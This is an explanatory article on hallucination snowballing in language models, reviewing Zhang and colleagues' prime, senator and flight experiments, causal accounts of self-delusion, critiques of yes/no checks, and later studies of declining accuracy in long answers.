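# Snowballing errors in language models that take their own earlier outputs as evidence

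## How a model reads its own words, and what counts as snowballing

In hallucination snowballing, a large language model makes a false statement early in an answer, then makes further false statements to support it. The model often rejects these later statements when asked about them in a fresh conversation. Zhang, Press and colleagues named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 said it does not.

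To see how this can happen at all, it helps to know how these models produce text.

### One token at a time

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it has been added, "Darwin" is likely to come next.

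The *context* is all the text the model takes in at a given step: its instructions, the user's question, and everything the model has already written. Normally, a token stays in the context once it is added. Even if the model writes "sorry, that was wrong", the wrong words still influence every later prediction.

There are several ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same context always gives the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's small example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the top token's probability from 0.44 to 0.95. If an answer changes under greedy decoding, the context must have changed. Sampled answers can differ even when the context is the same, so a researcher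 has to run the same question many times and compare rates. Sampling can also add a word to the context by chance when the model gave it only a modest probability.

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. At each position it gets the true preceding text, even when its earlier guesses were wrong. The standard name for this is teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). The model therefore practises on text written by others, and it continues its own text, mistakes included, only when someone uses it to write or a later stage of training has it do so.

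A model that opens with "No" and then explains has made a *commitment*, meaning that it has stated an answer before doing the work needed to find it. In a *chain of thought*, the model writes out reasoning steps before its final answer, so the answer can draw on them. Users can get one by asking for it. A *thinking model* has learned to write long chains through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and rewards make successful kinds of attempt more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek-AI rewarded a model for correct final answers and a simple layout, and did not score the content of its reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began writing "wait" and going back over earlier steps. The earlier steps, including wrong ones, still stay in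 the context.

A model's first mistake needs a separate explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) to two sources. One is facts with no learnable pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model cannot work out if the training text hardly mentions them. The other is tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so that guessing scores better on average. Their argument does not depend on models writing word by word, and it does not explain why a model's later output would support the first error.

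### Seeing a choice and making one

The theory of causation offers one answer, based on the difference between observing something and doing it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain this difference with a lawn sprinkler in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. A farmer who sees in the records that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the rain, but a farmer who sets the sprinkler to ten minutes learns nothing about the season. The first farmer *conditions* on the ten minutes and the second *intervenes*. The usual notation marks an intervention with a *do-operator*, and P(slippery | do(ten minutes)) can differ from P(slippery | ten minutes).

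*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this to models that imitate experts. Its smallest example is a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model then learns from records of these games, which show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

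The model predicts as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability ½. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and predicts a prize with probability 1. This prediction is correct because the records contain no frogs.

Now let the model play. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats that pick as it treated the expert's picks, it infers that the prize must be in box 1:

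P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

It would have been just as certain about box 2. Its real chance of a prize is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*: the model infers a fact about the world from its own action, as if an informed person had taken it. The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention. The model chose without knowing where the prize was, so the choice carries no information about that:

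P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = P(prize in box 1) = ½

More records of the same kind would not help, since the model already predicts them perfectly. The delusion arises because the prize's location, which is missing from the model's input, shaped the expert's choices but does not shape the model's. If the input included the location, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer and there would be no delusion.

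Ortega and colleagues also tried a longer game, in which a deluded player could recover after seeing a bad result. The game has five slot-machine arms, and the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert being imitated pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In two of the three runs they print, the model that conditioned on its own pulls settled on a wrong arm. In one of those runs, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. The model that treated its past pulls as interventions ended on the best arm in all three of its runs.

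The losses failed to correct the first model because it counted its own pulls as an expert's. An expert's pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by six (0.6 against 0.1), but a loss on arm 3 divides those odds by only three (0.25 against 0.75). Each losing pull therefore doubled the model's odds on arm 3.

### The same mistake in text

For a language model, the actions are the tokens it writes, and the hidden variable is whatever the people who wrote its training text knew but did not write down. People who say who wrote a research paper have usually seen the paper, so their statement is good evidence. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that does not know a paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". Its context now says that Maxwell is the author. If the model treats this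 like a statement from its training text, it takes its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and bases what it writes next on that evidence.

A made-up case with numbers shows how large the effect can be. Someone asks whether 9677 is prime. Before any calculation, the model assigns probability 0.6 to the number being composite (that is, not prime). The people whose writing it learned from answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. There are then two ways for the answer "No, it is not prime" to come about:

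- the number is composite and the writer is right: 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57
- the number is prime and the writer is wrong: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02

So "No" has a total probability of 0.59, and greedy decoding picks it and adds it to the context. If the model then treats it as an answer from one of those writers, the probability that the number is composite rises to 0.57/0.59, or about 0.97. If the model treats it as its own output, the probability stays at 0.6, because choosing the word involved no new arithmetic.

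The model also becomes more confident when it writes the less likely answer. If it samples its answer, it will write "Yes" 41% of the time, and the same reasoning will then raise the probability that the number is prime from 0.4 to 0.38/0.41, or about 0.93. Whichever answer it writes, the model ends up more than 90% sure of it. The size of the shift depends on how well informed the writers were. If they had been right only 70% of the time, writing "No" would have raised the model's probability that the number is not prime from 0.6 to 0.78. If they had always been right, that probability would have risen to 1, as in the prize-or-frog game.

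At 0.97, the natural next step is to explain why the number is composite, and in human text such an explanation usually names a factor. The model has no factor to name, but something like 13 × 745 would look like a normal part of the explanation.

(Treating the word as an intervention would not erase it from the page, by the way. The next sentence still has to follow a "No". What the do-operator removes is the inference from the word back to the number.)

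The example also suggests that the effect should be small if the model first writes out trial divisions and none finds a factor. The context then already contains what a well-informed writer would know, so the probability that the number is prime is near 1 before the model answers, and the answer can barely raise it. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that self-delusion fades as the observations reveal more of the hidden information.

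Some kinds of further training may also help. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of decision problems, an idealised model loses this delusion when it is repeatedly retrained on its own actions with feedback on how they turned out. Their experiments used small models playing simple games. The reinforcement learning that produces thinking models is broadly similar, so there is some reason to expect less self-delusion in them than in a model fresh from pretraining. Adding a model's own writing to its training text without such feedback should make self-delusion worse, and Ortega and colleagues expect it only to confirm the model's errors.

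This calculation describes an ideal reasoner that mishandles one piece of evidence. A real network outputs probabilities for tokens, and we need not assume that it stores a number like 0.6 for "9677 is composite". Experiments are needed to find out whether anything like this inference happens inside real models.

### What counts as snowballing

The term has spread to almost any situation where errors follow errors, so it needs a definition. Here a case counts as snowballing if it meets three conditions:

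1. The model states something false early in its output.
2. It goes on to make a further false claim that supports the first.
3. The same model rejects that further claim in a *separate check*, that is, when someone asks about it in a new session that does not contain the original answer.

A claim that meets the second and third conditions is a *snowballed claim*. This follows Zhang and colleagues, who did not count false claims that the model failed to reject. The definition depends only on what a model writes, whatever the cause. Self-delusion is one possible cause; Zhang and colleagues suspected a tendency to stay consistent with the text so far.

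The third condition excludes plain ignorance. If a model names the wrong university for a senator in its answer, and names the same one when asked afresh, it simply has the fact wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports a survey of 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, 19 of whom ranked this distinction, between missing knowledge and misused knowledge, first among the ways to sort hallucinations.

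In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors due to ignorance from errors that models make despite knowing the answer. They put each trivia question to a model six times. They counted the model as ignorant if the right answer never appeared and as knowing if it appeared every time, and they set the mixed cases aside. Adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the models knew, but only about 1% to 3% of those due to ignorance.

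Their results also show a weakness in the separate check. When they asked the known questions again after a harmless instruction to be accurate and one worked example, three small open models still got between 4% and 12% of them wrong, even though the context contained no earlier mistake. So when a model makes a false claim and later rejects it, the earlier error may have caused the claim, or the model may have slipped on something it usually gets right. We can't tell which from a single case, so we need to check whether such claims are more common after an error than without one.

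When three wrong question-and-answer pairs came before the question instead (such as one giving helium's symbol as H), the error rate on known questions rose to between 11% and 24%. Simhi and colleagues call this setting "snowballing", but it does not meet the definition above, because the new wrong answers are about unrelated questions and do not support the earlier ones. The result still shows that mistakes in the context can lead to new errors when the model is not justifying the old ones.

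Snowballing is also different from valid reasoning from a false premise. Suppose a model has written that 9677 is not prime and continues, "so it has a divisor other than 1 and itself". That conclusion is false, but it follows from the premise, and a person who believed the premise ought to draw it. By contrast, "13 × 745 = 9677" is wrong whether or not one accepts that premise. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call a step that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong earlier step an *accumulation error*, and a step that is wrong in itself a *native error*. Their method finds the earlier steps that a given step relies on, checks the step against only those, and then traces the faulty premises forward.

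The wording of a separate check can make a correct inference from an earlier mistake look like a snowballed claim. Suppose a model misreads 12 boxes of pencils as 15, then writes that 15 boxes of 4 make 60 pencils. It will rightly agree if asked whether 15 × 4 is 60. But if it is asked to read the original problem and say whether there are 60 pencils, it may rightly disagree, and a careless experimenter would then record a snowballed claim even though the model had only multiplied correctly. The check has to test the part of the claim that does not depend on the earlier mistake.

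Errors can also accumulate independently, without one causing another. If a model gets each step of a task wrong 2% of the time, regardless of what came before, it will make at least one mistake in about 64% of fifty-step tasks (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Long outputs would therefore often contain errors even without snowballing. In *self-conditioning*, earlier errors in the context raise the error rate per step. This is broader than snowballing because the later errors need not defend the earlier ones.

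Even a rising error rate may not mean that earlier mistakes caused later ones, since a hard question can produce both. A model that is weak on medieval history will tend to get several dates wrong in one answer whether or not the first error affected the second. Comparing answers that began badly with answers that began well therefore mixes the effect of the first mistake with the difficulty of the question. *Error injection* avoids this by keeping the question the same, putting a chosen mistake into the context, and comparing what the model writes next with what it writes without the mistake.

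## Primes, senators and flights: the experiment that named the effect

To collect many snowballed claims, Zhang and colleagues needed questions that a model would answer immediately, often wrongly, and then defend with a claim that is easy to check. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions and tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them in April and May 2023. They later added an open model, LLaMA-2-70B-chat. The main runs used greedy decoding, with no worked examples in the prompts.

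Each question in the first set asks whether a number is prime. All 500 numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always "Yes", and a model that answers "No" tends to justify this with a factorisation. Each question in the second set asks whether any US senator has represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs for which such a senator exists, so the right answer is always "No". Each question in the third set lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The right answer is always "No", because the cities fall into two groups with no flights between them.

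A prime has no factors except 1 and itself, and any route between the two groups of cities has to include a flight that is not on the list. A model that tries to justify a wrong answer therefore has to write something false, so we learn little from the false explanation alone. The experiment can show whether models defend a wrong answer or take it back, and whether they would accept the same defence in a fresh session.

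In one answer, GPT-4 said there was a route from city F to city I and listed five flights: F to H, H to K, K to G, G to B and B to I. Only the flight from K to G, which would connect the two groups of cities, was missing from the flights given in the prompt.

For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate check on the supporting claim in each wrong answer. They picked out the false flights by hand and used GPT-3.5 to pick out factors and senators' names. For a factorisation, they asked about each factor separately. For a senator, they asked one question about the state and one about the college, and for a flight they repeated the list of flights and asked whether the flight was valid. GPT-4's factorisation of 9677 included 745, which cannot be a factor because every multiple of 745 ends in 0 or 5.

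### What a model can work out before its first word

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing on questions that meet two conditions. First, the question encourages the model to commit to an answer before explaining it. Yes/no questions do this because people usually answer them in that order, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 opened with "Yes" or "No" about 96% and 98% of the time. Second, the problem takes more sequential steps than the model can carry out before it writes that word, so some of its opening words will be wrong.

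The second condition comes from the design of the transformer, the kind of network all three models use. To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs another's result has to happen in a later layer. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit because each new token brings another pass through the layers, with the earlier results now in the context.

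William Merrill, who also worked on the snowballing study, and Ashish Sabharwal had proved a precise version of this limit. If a transformer calculates with limited precision, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. By a standard conjecture, this class excludes graph connectivity, the general problem of telling whether a route exists between two places on a map. The conjecture implies that every method for solving this problem, including those faster than following one flight at a time, needs more parallel rounds as the map grows. For primality, the argument also assumes that no method can test for primes using only a very small working memory.

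The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it applies only above some level of difficulty. Their own questions are small. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a large network to store as a list. In the map they print, each group has one starting city with flights to two others, and each of those has flights to two more, so no route is longer than two flights. One can show that no route leads from B to E by tracing E back to H and H back to N, which has no incoming flights. A network with dozens of layers has room for those two lookups. The senator questions require searching memory, which the theorem does not cover. The complexity argument is therefore a good reason to expect trouble on large problems, but it does not prove that these models could not have answered these questions in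 one pass.

### How often the models rejected their own claims

In the 2023 runs, GPT-3.5 answered 60% of the questions wrongly, LLaMA-2 67% and GPT-4 83%. The models then justified their wrong answers, except in a few cases where GPT-4 corrected its mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its false claims as false, LLaMA-2 94% and GPT-4 87%.

Each of those figures is an average of three percentages, one per set of questions. The table gives the counts behind them and the results of a March 2024 rerun of the two OpenAI models. Each entry shows how many wrong answers rested on a claim the model later rejected, out of all its wrong answers to the 500 questions.

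| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 396 of 410 (97%) | 125 of 339 (37%) | 98 of 153 (64%) |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 417 of 442 (94%) | 346 of 374 (93%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 474 of 487 (97%) | 215 of 248 (87%) | 257 of 265 (97%) |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 464 of 485 (96%) | 470 of 473 (99%) | 363 of 371 or 471 |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 356 of 381 (93%) | 478 of 494 (97%) | 237 of 263 (90%) |

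(Two of the senator entries for GPT-3.5 contain misprints. For 2023 the paper gives 98 of 153 as 68.6%, and the 67% average relies on that figure; with 64% it would be 66%. For 2024 it gives the number of wrong answers as 371 in one place and 471 in another.)

GPT-3.5's 67% combines very different results. In 2023 it rejected nearly all of its invented flights, but only 36.9% of its false factorisations. Most of its false claims about primes were therefore not snowballed, and an inability to divide could explain them. Ten months later, after OpenAI had changed the model, it rejected 99% of its false factorisations, and its error rate on the primality questions had risen from 68% to 95%.

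Greedy decoding did not cause most of the errors. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4 still got 82% of the questions wrong and still rejected 85% of its false claims. The other two models' error rates changed by at most four percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one overall. In principle, a text that starts with the right answer, or delays answering, can end up more probable than one that starts with a wrong answer and has to continue with an improbable explanation. They could run it only on LLaMA-2. With ten candidates, the model's errors fell from 248 to 176 on primes but rose from 265 to 365 on senators, and its average error rate stayed at 67%.

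An error rate measured only on primes is hard to interpret, however, because it depends on which answer the model tends to give. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, added 500 composite numbers from the same range to the same 500 primes. When they asked for a bare yes or no, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got between 50% and 60% right, where random guessing would get 50%. When they asked for reasoning first, the June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and the March version of GPT-3.5 called 84.8% composite.

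The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a similar test with 500 harder composites, none with a factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test containing only primes, the March version would therefore get almost every answer right and the June version almost every answer wrong, though neither can tell primes from composites.

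This also limits what the complexity argument can explain. A model that could not do the calculation and guessed evenly would be wrong about half the time, but GPT-4 in March 2024 was wrong on 98.8% of the primes. It may have guessed because it could not do the calculation, but only a strong preference for "No" would produce that error rate. This matters little for the study of snowballing, which needs wrong first words, whatever their cause. But GPT-4's higher error rate in 2023 is not evidence that it was worse at these problems than GPT-3.5.

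### Working first, answering afterwards

If the errors come from committing to an answer too early, the natural remedy is to have the model reason before it answers. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every question. Across 1,500 questions, GPT-4's errors fell from 1,251 to 58 and GPT-3.5's from 902 to 141. With the prompt, neither model got any senator questions wrong. LLaMA-2 did not improve overall, with 1,000 errors before and 1,003 after, and it did much worse on primes.

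With the added sentence, GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and it rejected the supporting claim in 55 of them. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues stressed that snowballing still occurred in 95% of the cases where the model failed, but the number of such answers had fallen from 1,086 to 55.

In some of the remaining cases, one error within the reasoning itself leads to another. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that city E had three flights out, when it had two, and then listed three, the last to city C. In a separate session, it wrote that there was no flight from E to C.

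The improvement disappeared after a modest change to the questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote composite versions that each asked about three numbers, three states or three pairs of cities at once. Even when told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 57% of these wrong and GPT-3.5 got 60% wrong. Across all three sets, each model rejected about 77% of the false claims behind its errors.

A question with three parts gives a model three chances to make a mistake, but that accounts for only some of the rise in errors. With the same instruction, GPT-4 had got 7.4% of single primality questions wrong. If it had made errors at that rate on each of three numbers, independently, it would have got about 21% of the composite questions wrong (1 − 0.926³), but it got 70% wrong. The same calculation predicts 12% for flights, where the actual figure was 40%. GPT-4 made no errors on single senator questions but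 got 60% of the composite ones wrong. When Zhang and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had again committed to answers early, despite the instruction.

Whether the instruction to think step by step works also depends on the version of the model. Chen and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-4 this instruction and asked them about the 500 primes. The March 2023 version called about 2% of them composite, while the June version called about 98% composite. The June version had largely stopped writing out steps, and its average reply was about four characters long.

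In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason. Asked about 17077, it wrote "No", went through possible divisors, found none, and concluded that 17077 is prime, so the initial error did not snowball. An early "No" makes a false factorisation more likely, perhaps much more likely, but doesn't guarantee one. The request for steps may have helped, since it calls for a list of divisions rather than a justification of the answer.

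Zhang and colleagues suspected that exposure bias, the gap between training and use that teacher forcing creates, was the cause of the snowballing. They proposed training models on examples in which a writer takes back a mistake.

### Did the models know better?

On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues also concluded from the high rejection rates that the models had the knowledge to see that their claims were wrong. But the right reply in the prime and flight checks is always "No", so a model that said "No" every time, without doing any arithmetic or reading any list, would get a perfect score.

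Zhang and colleagues measured how often models reject false factors, but not how often they reject true ones, which would have served as a control. They could have asked whether 13 divides 9685, which it does, as well as whether it divides 9677. Suppose a model rejects 97% of false factors. Its rejections would be almost no evidence that it can tell true factors from false ones if it also rejected 90% of true factors, but good evidence if it rejected only 5%.

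The suspicion that the models simply favour "No" is strongest for the primes. In March 2024, GPT-4 answered "No" to 494 of the 500 primality questions, then answered "No" again in 478 of those 494 cases when asked to check the factorisation. GPT-3.5's change between the two runs looks similar, since it became much more likely to deny both that a number was prime and that a factor divided it. Better arithmetic would explain only the second change, while a growing preference for "No" would explain both.

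The flight results are more convincing. The correct answer to every flight question was "No", so a preference for "No" can't explain the mistakes. In the 2023 runs, the three models said "Yes" to between 82% and 97% of these questions. The wording of the check, unlike that of the original question, could still bias the models' answers. But the check only asks whether one flight appears in a list of twelve, which these models can probably manage. Even without a control, the invented flights are the best evidence in the study that models write things they would reject elsewhere.

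The senator checks include a partial control, because one of the two claims they test is often true. GPT-4 correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire. In the same example, GPT-4 had originally written that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school. Zhang and colleagues then asked whether his alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, and GPT-4 replied that it was Bowdoin. They counted this as GPT-4 rejecting its earlier claim, but both answers name Bowdoin, and the question didn't mention law school, which was the invented part. If many of the checks went this way, the 74% for GPT-4 on senators is too high.

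Later work confirms that models can favour "No" for reasons unrelated to the truth. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and three small open models the same questions in two forms, one calling for "Yes" or "No" and the other for a choice between two statements. The yes/no form made the models favour the negative answer, most of all on questions they lacked the knowledge to answer, where the bias appeared in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers allowed "Unanswerable" for those questions, GPT-4o switched to it in more than half of the cases where it had said "No". A "No" to "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" may therefore only mean that the model lacks the answer.

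Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found much the same with five models and questions about English legal texts. Rewording a choice between two labels as a yes/no question raised the number of answers on the "No" side by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models still leaned towards "No" when asked whether they disagreed with a statement, where "No" meant agreeing. The German and Polish questions showed no consistent pattern.

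Not every model leans this way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds strong yes/no preferences in current models, including thinking models, but some lean towards "Yes" and others towards "No". A model that leans towards "Yes" would accept its own false factors in a separate check even if it could divide correctly, so the check would understate snowballing.

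The questions can be designed to avoid this problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which tests ten frontier models on moral dilemmas, points out that a "Yes" combines a judgment of the statement, a preference for the word, and a preference for whichever option comes first. Varying each of these separately shows which one is affecting the answer. For 9677, that would mean also asking whether division by 13 leaves a remainder, so that the correct answer becomes "Yes", and changing the order of the two answers offered in the question.

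Another solution is to avoid yes/no checks, as *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) does. Yang and Jia asked three open models of seven to eight billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model named Hillary Clinton, they asked it separately where she was born. A bias toward answering "No" cannot produce the reply "Chicago". They kept the wrong answers that a model contradicted when asked separately and, as a control, correct answers for which it also got the separate questions right. Then they let the model continue writing after its original answer to see whether it would retract it.

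The models seldom took back their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 took back 26% of them on questions like the one about New York, and the other two models took back 11% and 13%. On a second set of questions, about the children of little-known parents, the rates ranged from 1.5% to 15%. When the models did take back an answer, it was usually wrong. These results support the broad claim that a model can fail to take back an answer it would contradict elsewhere. They cannot replace Zhang and colleagues' rejection rates, because Yang and Jia chose wrong answers that the models contradicted elsewhere, and those answers were initial errors, not claims defending an earlier error.

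Yang and Jia also trained a simple classifier on unrelated questions to tell right answers from wrong ones by a model's internal activity. They then applied it at the moment the model finished its own answer. The classifier was poor at telling whether the answer was right, but much better at predicting whether the model would withdraw it. When they shifted the internal activity in the direction the classifier associated with wrong answers, the models withdrew more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones.

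This makes "the model knew" ambiguous. A model may have stored a fact that it can give when asked the right question, yet write a wrong answer without anything in its processing marking it as wrong. If the model rejects the claim in a separate session, that is evidence that it stored the fact, but it doesn't show that the model registered the claim as false while writing it. People usually mean this second kind of knowing when they say that someone knew better.

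### Newer models

People still use the three sets of questions, though often only for the first stage. garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, has a test built on each set. According to AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 and Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct each passed on all 100 flight questions, and gemma-3n-E4B-it, a small model from Google, passed on 90. Copies of the flight data from before 27 May 2023 are unsuitable for rerunning the test because they contain a faulty file, which Zhang and colleagues replaced that day.

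That is a large change from 2023, when the best of the three models was wrong on 82% of the flight questions. But the automatic marker for this test is called "DontStartYes", so an answer seems to pass as long as it doesn't open with "Yes". A model that reasoned first and then invented a route would pass, and so would one that said "No" to everything. The scores suggest that newer models have mostly stopped opening with the wrong word on these questions, but they don't measure what happens after a newer model has made a mistake.

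*SCE* (2025) pairs the prime and senator questions with ready-made wrong answers to test methods of detecting hallucinations, so the models never defend their own mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) is closer to the original question. It uses a different method and finds runs of unsupported claims in open Qwen3 models.

Thinking models make an error similar to the invented flight. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) gave such models puzzles about colouring the points of a graph so that no two linked points share a colour. Every model whose chain of thought was visible sometimes made up links. Some of the puzzles that a model wrongly declared impossible would have been impossible if the made-up links had existed. This suggests that the false links came first and led to the wrong answer, whereas in the flight experiment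 the model gave its wrong answer first and then invented a flight to support it.

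## Biographies and other long factual answers

A biography consists of many separate facts rather than a verdict and its defense, so a wrong birth year gives a writer no reason to get the next fact wrong. Even so, Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FActScore* (2023) that later facts were less accurate in biographies from all three commercial language model systems they tested. They split the biographies into single facts and had people check each one against Wikipedia. They suggested two reasons for the decline. Biographies tend to open with facts that training text mentions often, such as nationality and profession. Early errors may also cause later ones, and only this second explanation would resemble snowballing.

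Most later studies found a similar decline. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, showed that models tend to write correct facts first and then drift into incorrect ones, so stopping early makes a biography more accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that GPT-4o's 100-word biographies were about 94.5% accurate and its 500-word ones 90.5%. Image captions show the same pattern. In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026), 6.7% of first claims about objects named something that was not in the picture, compared with 19.9% of claims from the fourth onwards. However, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in errors towards the end of an answer.

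### Do bigger models get worse faster?

Kushal Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* makes the largest claim about this decline, that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster". Chakrabarti tested eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with thinking switched off. Most of the prompts came from LongFact++, which Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built for *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. These prompts ask for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. The other prompts asked for biographies or for descriptions of things that people had brought up in real chatbot conversations. Anthropic's Claude then split each answer into claims and looked for evidence for each, usually by searching the web. Chakrabarti counted a claim as false if Claude found no support for it.

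Chakrabarti used these labels to estimate how often a model's claims are false at the very start of an answer, and by what percentage that rate rises by the end. The first two columns of figures below give his estimates for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++. The end rates and the rise in percentage points are calculated from those estimates, and the last column comes from the slopes he fitted.

| Qwen3 model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
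|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 | 2.1 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 | 2.2 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 | 3.1 |

The relative rise is eleven times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. But the biggest model is far more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the start. In percentage points, the rise is largest in the 4B model and smaller in the three bigger models.

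The relative measure makes models with different starting rates hard to compare, because a rate can't go above 100%. A rate that starts at 63% can rise by at most 59% of its starting value, whereas one that starts at 11.1% can rise by 800%. This problem most affects the paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in the relative rise on biographies, from 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B to 229.6% for Qwen3-32B. The smaller model started out wrong on 90.1% of its claims, so its rate could not have risen by more than 11%.

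Percentage points have the opposite weakness, since they can understate the decline of a model that is rarely wrong. A fairer measure is the odds, the number of false claims for each true one, which has no upper limit. By that measure, the decline steepens from 0.6B to 4B and then shows no clear trend, although it is steepest for the 32B model.

The other two sets of prompts support the headline claim better. On biographies, the 32B model's error rate rose by about 32 points, more than any other Qwen3 model's. On the topics from chatbot conversations, it rose from 45% to about 85%, no better than the 4B model's final 82%. These sets are much smaller (64 people and 48 topics, against 401 LongFact++ prompts), and the results are uneven. The 14B model's error rate, for example, rose by only 17 points on the chatbot topics. So a bigger model can lose most of its lead over the course of a long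 answer, but on the largest set of prompts it keeps much of that lead.

The labels may also account for some of the rise. Obeso and colleagues tested a similar Claude labeller on Wikipedia passages in which they had planted errors. It caught 80.6% of the errors, but it also flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other details they had left unchanged. If such a labeller wrongly flags obscure facts more often than famous ones, accuracy will seem to fall when an answer moves on to obscure facts, even if the model is just as accurate about them.

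### After a false claim

Chakrabarti also compared how often a claim was false after a false claim and after a true one. He used only answers that contained both true and false claims, so that topics the model got entirely wrong would not dominate the result. In Qwen3-0.6B, 80% of claims after a false one were false, compared with 74% after a true one, a ratio of 1.08. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71.

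The same ceiling limits these ratios. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because 74% of its claims were false even after a true one. The rate of false claims is 6 points higher after a false claim than after a true one in the 0.6B model, and 20 or 21 points higher in the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models. The odds of a false claim are 1.4 times as high after a false claim in the smallest model, and 2.3 to 2.5 times as high in the other three. Both measures rise between 0.6B and 1.7B, but there is little sign of faster snowballing beyond that size.

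The comparison also doesn't show that the first false claim caused the second, since the model may be weak on the subject of both. Dropping the answers that are wrong throughout doesn't solve this, because a model can know an actor's films but not her childhood. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) faced the same problem in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They gave 16 small models five questions on one topic in a single prompt. Accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. It was 24% after three wrong answers in a row, but a run like that also suggests that the topic is hard.

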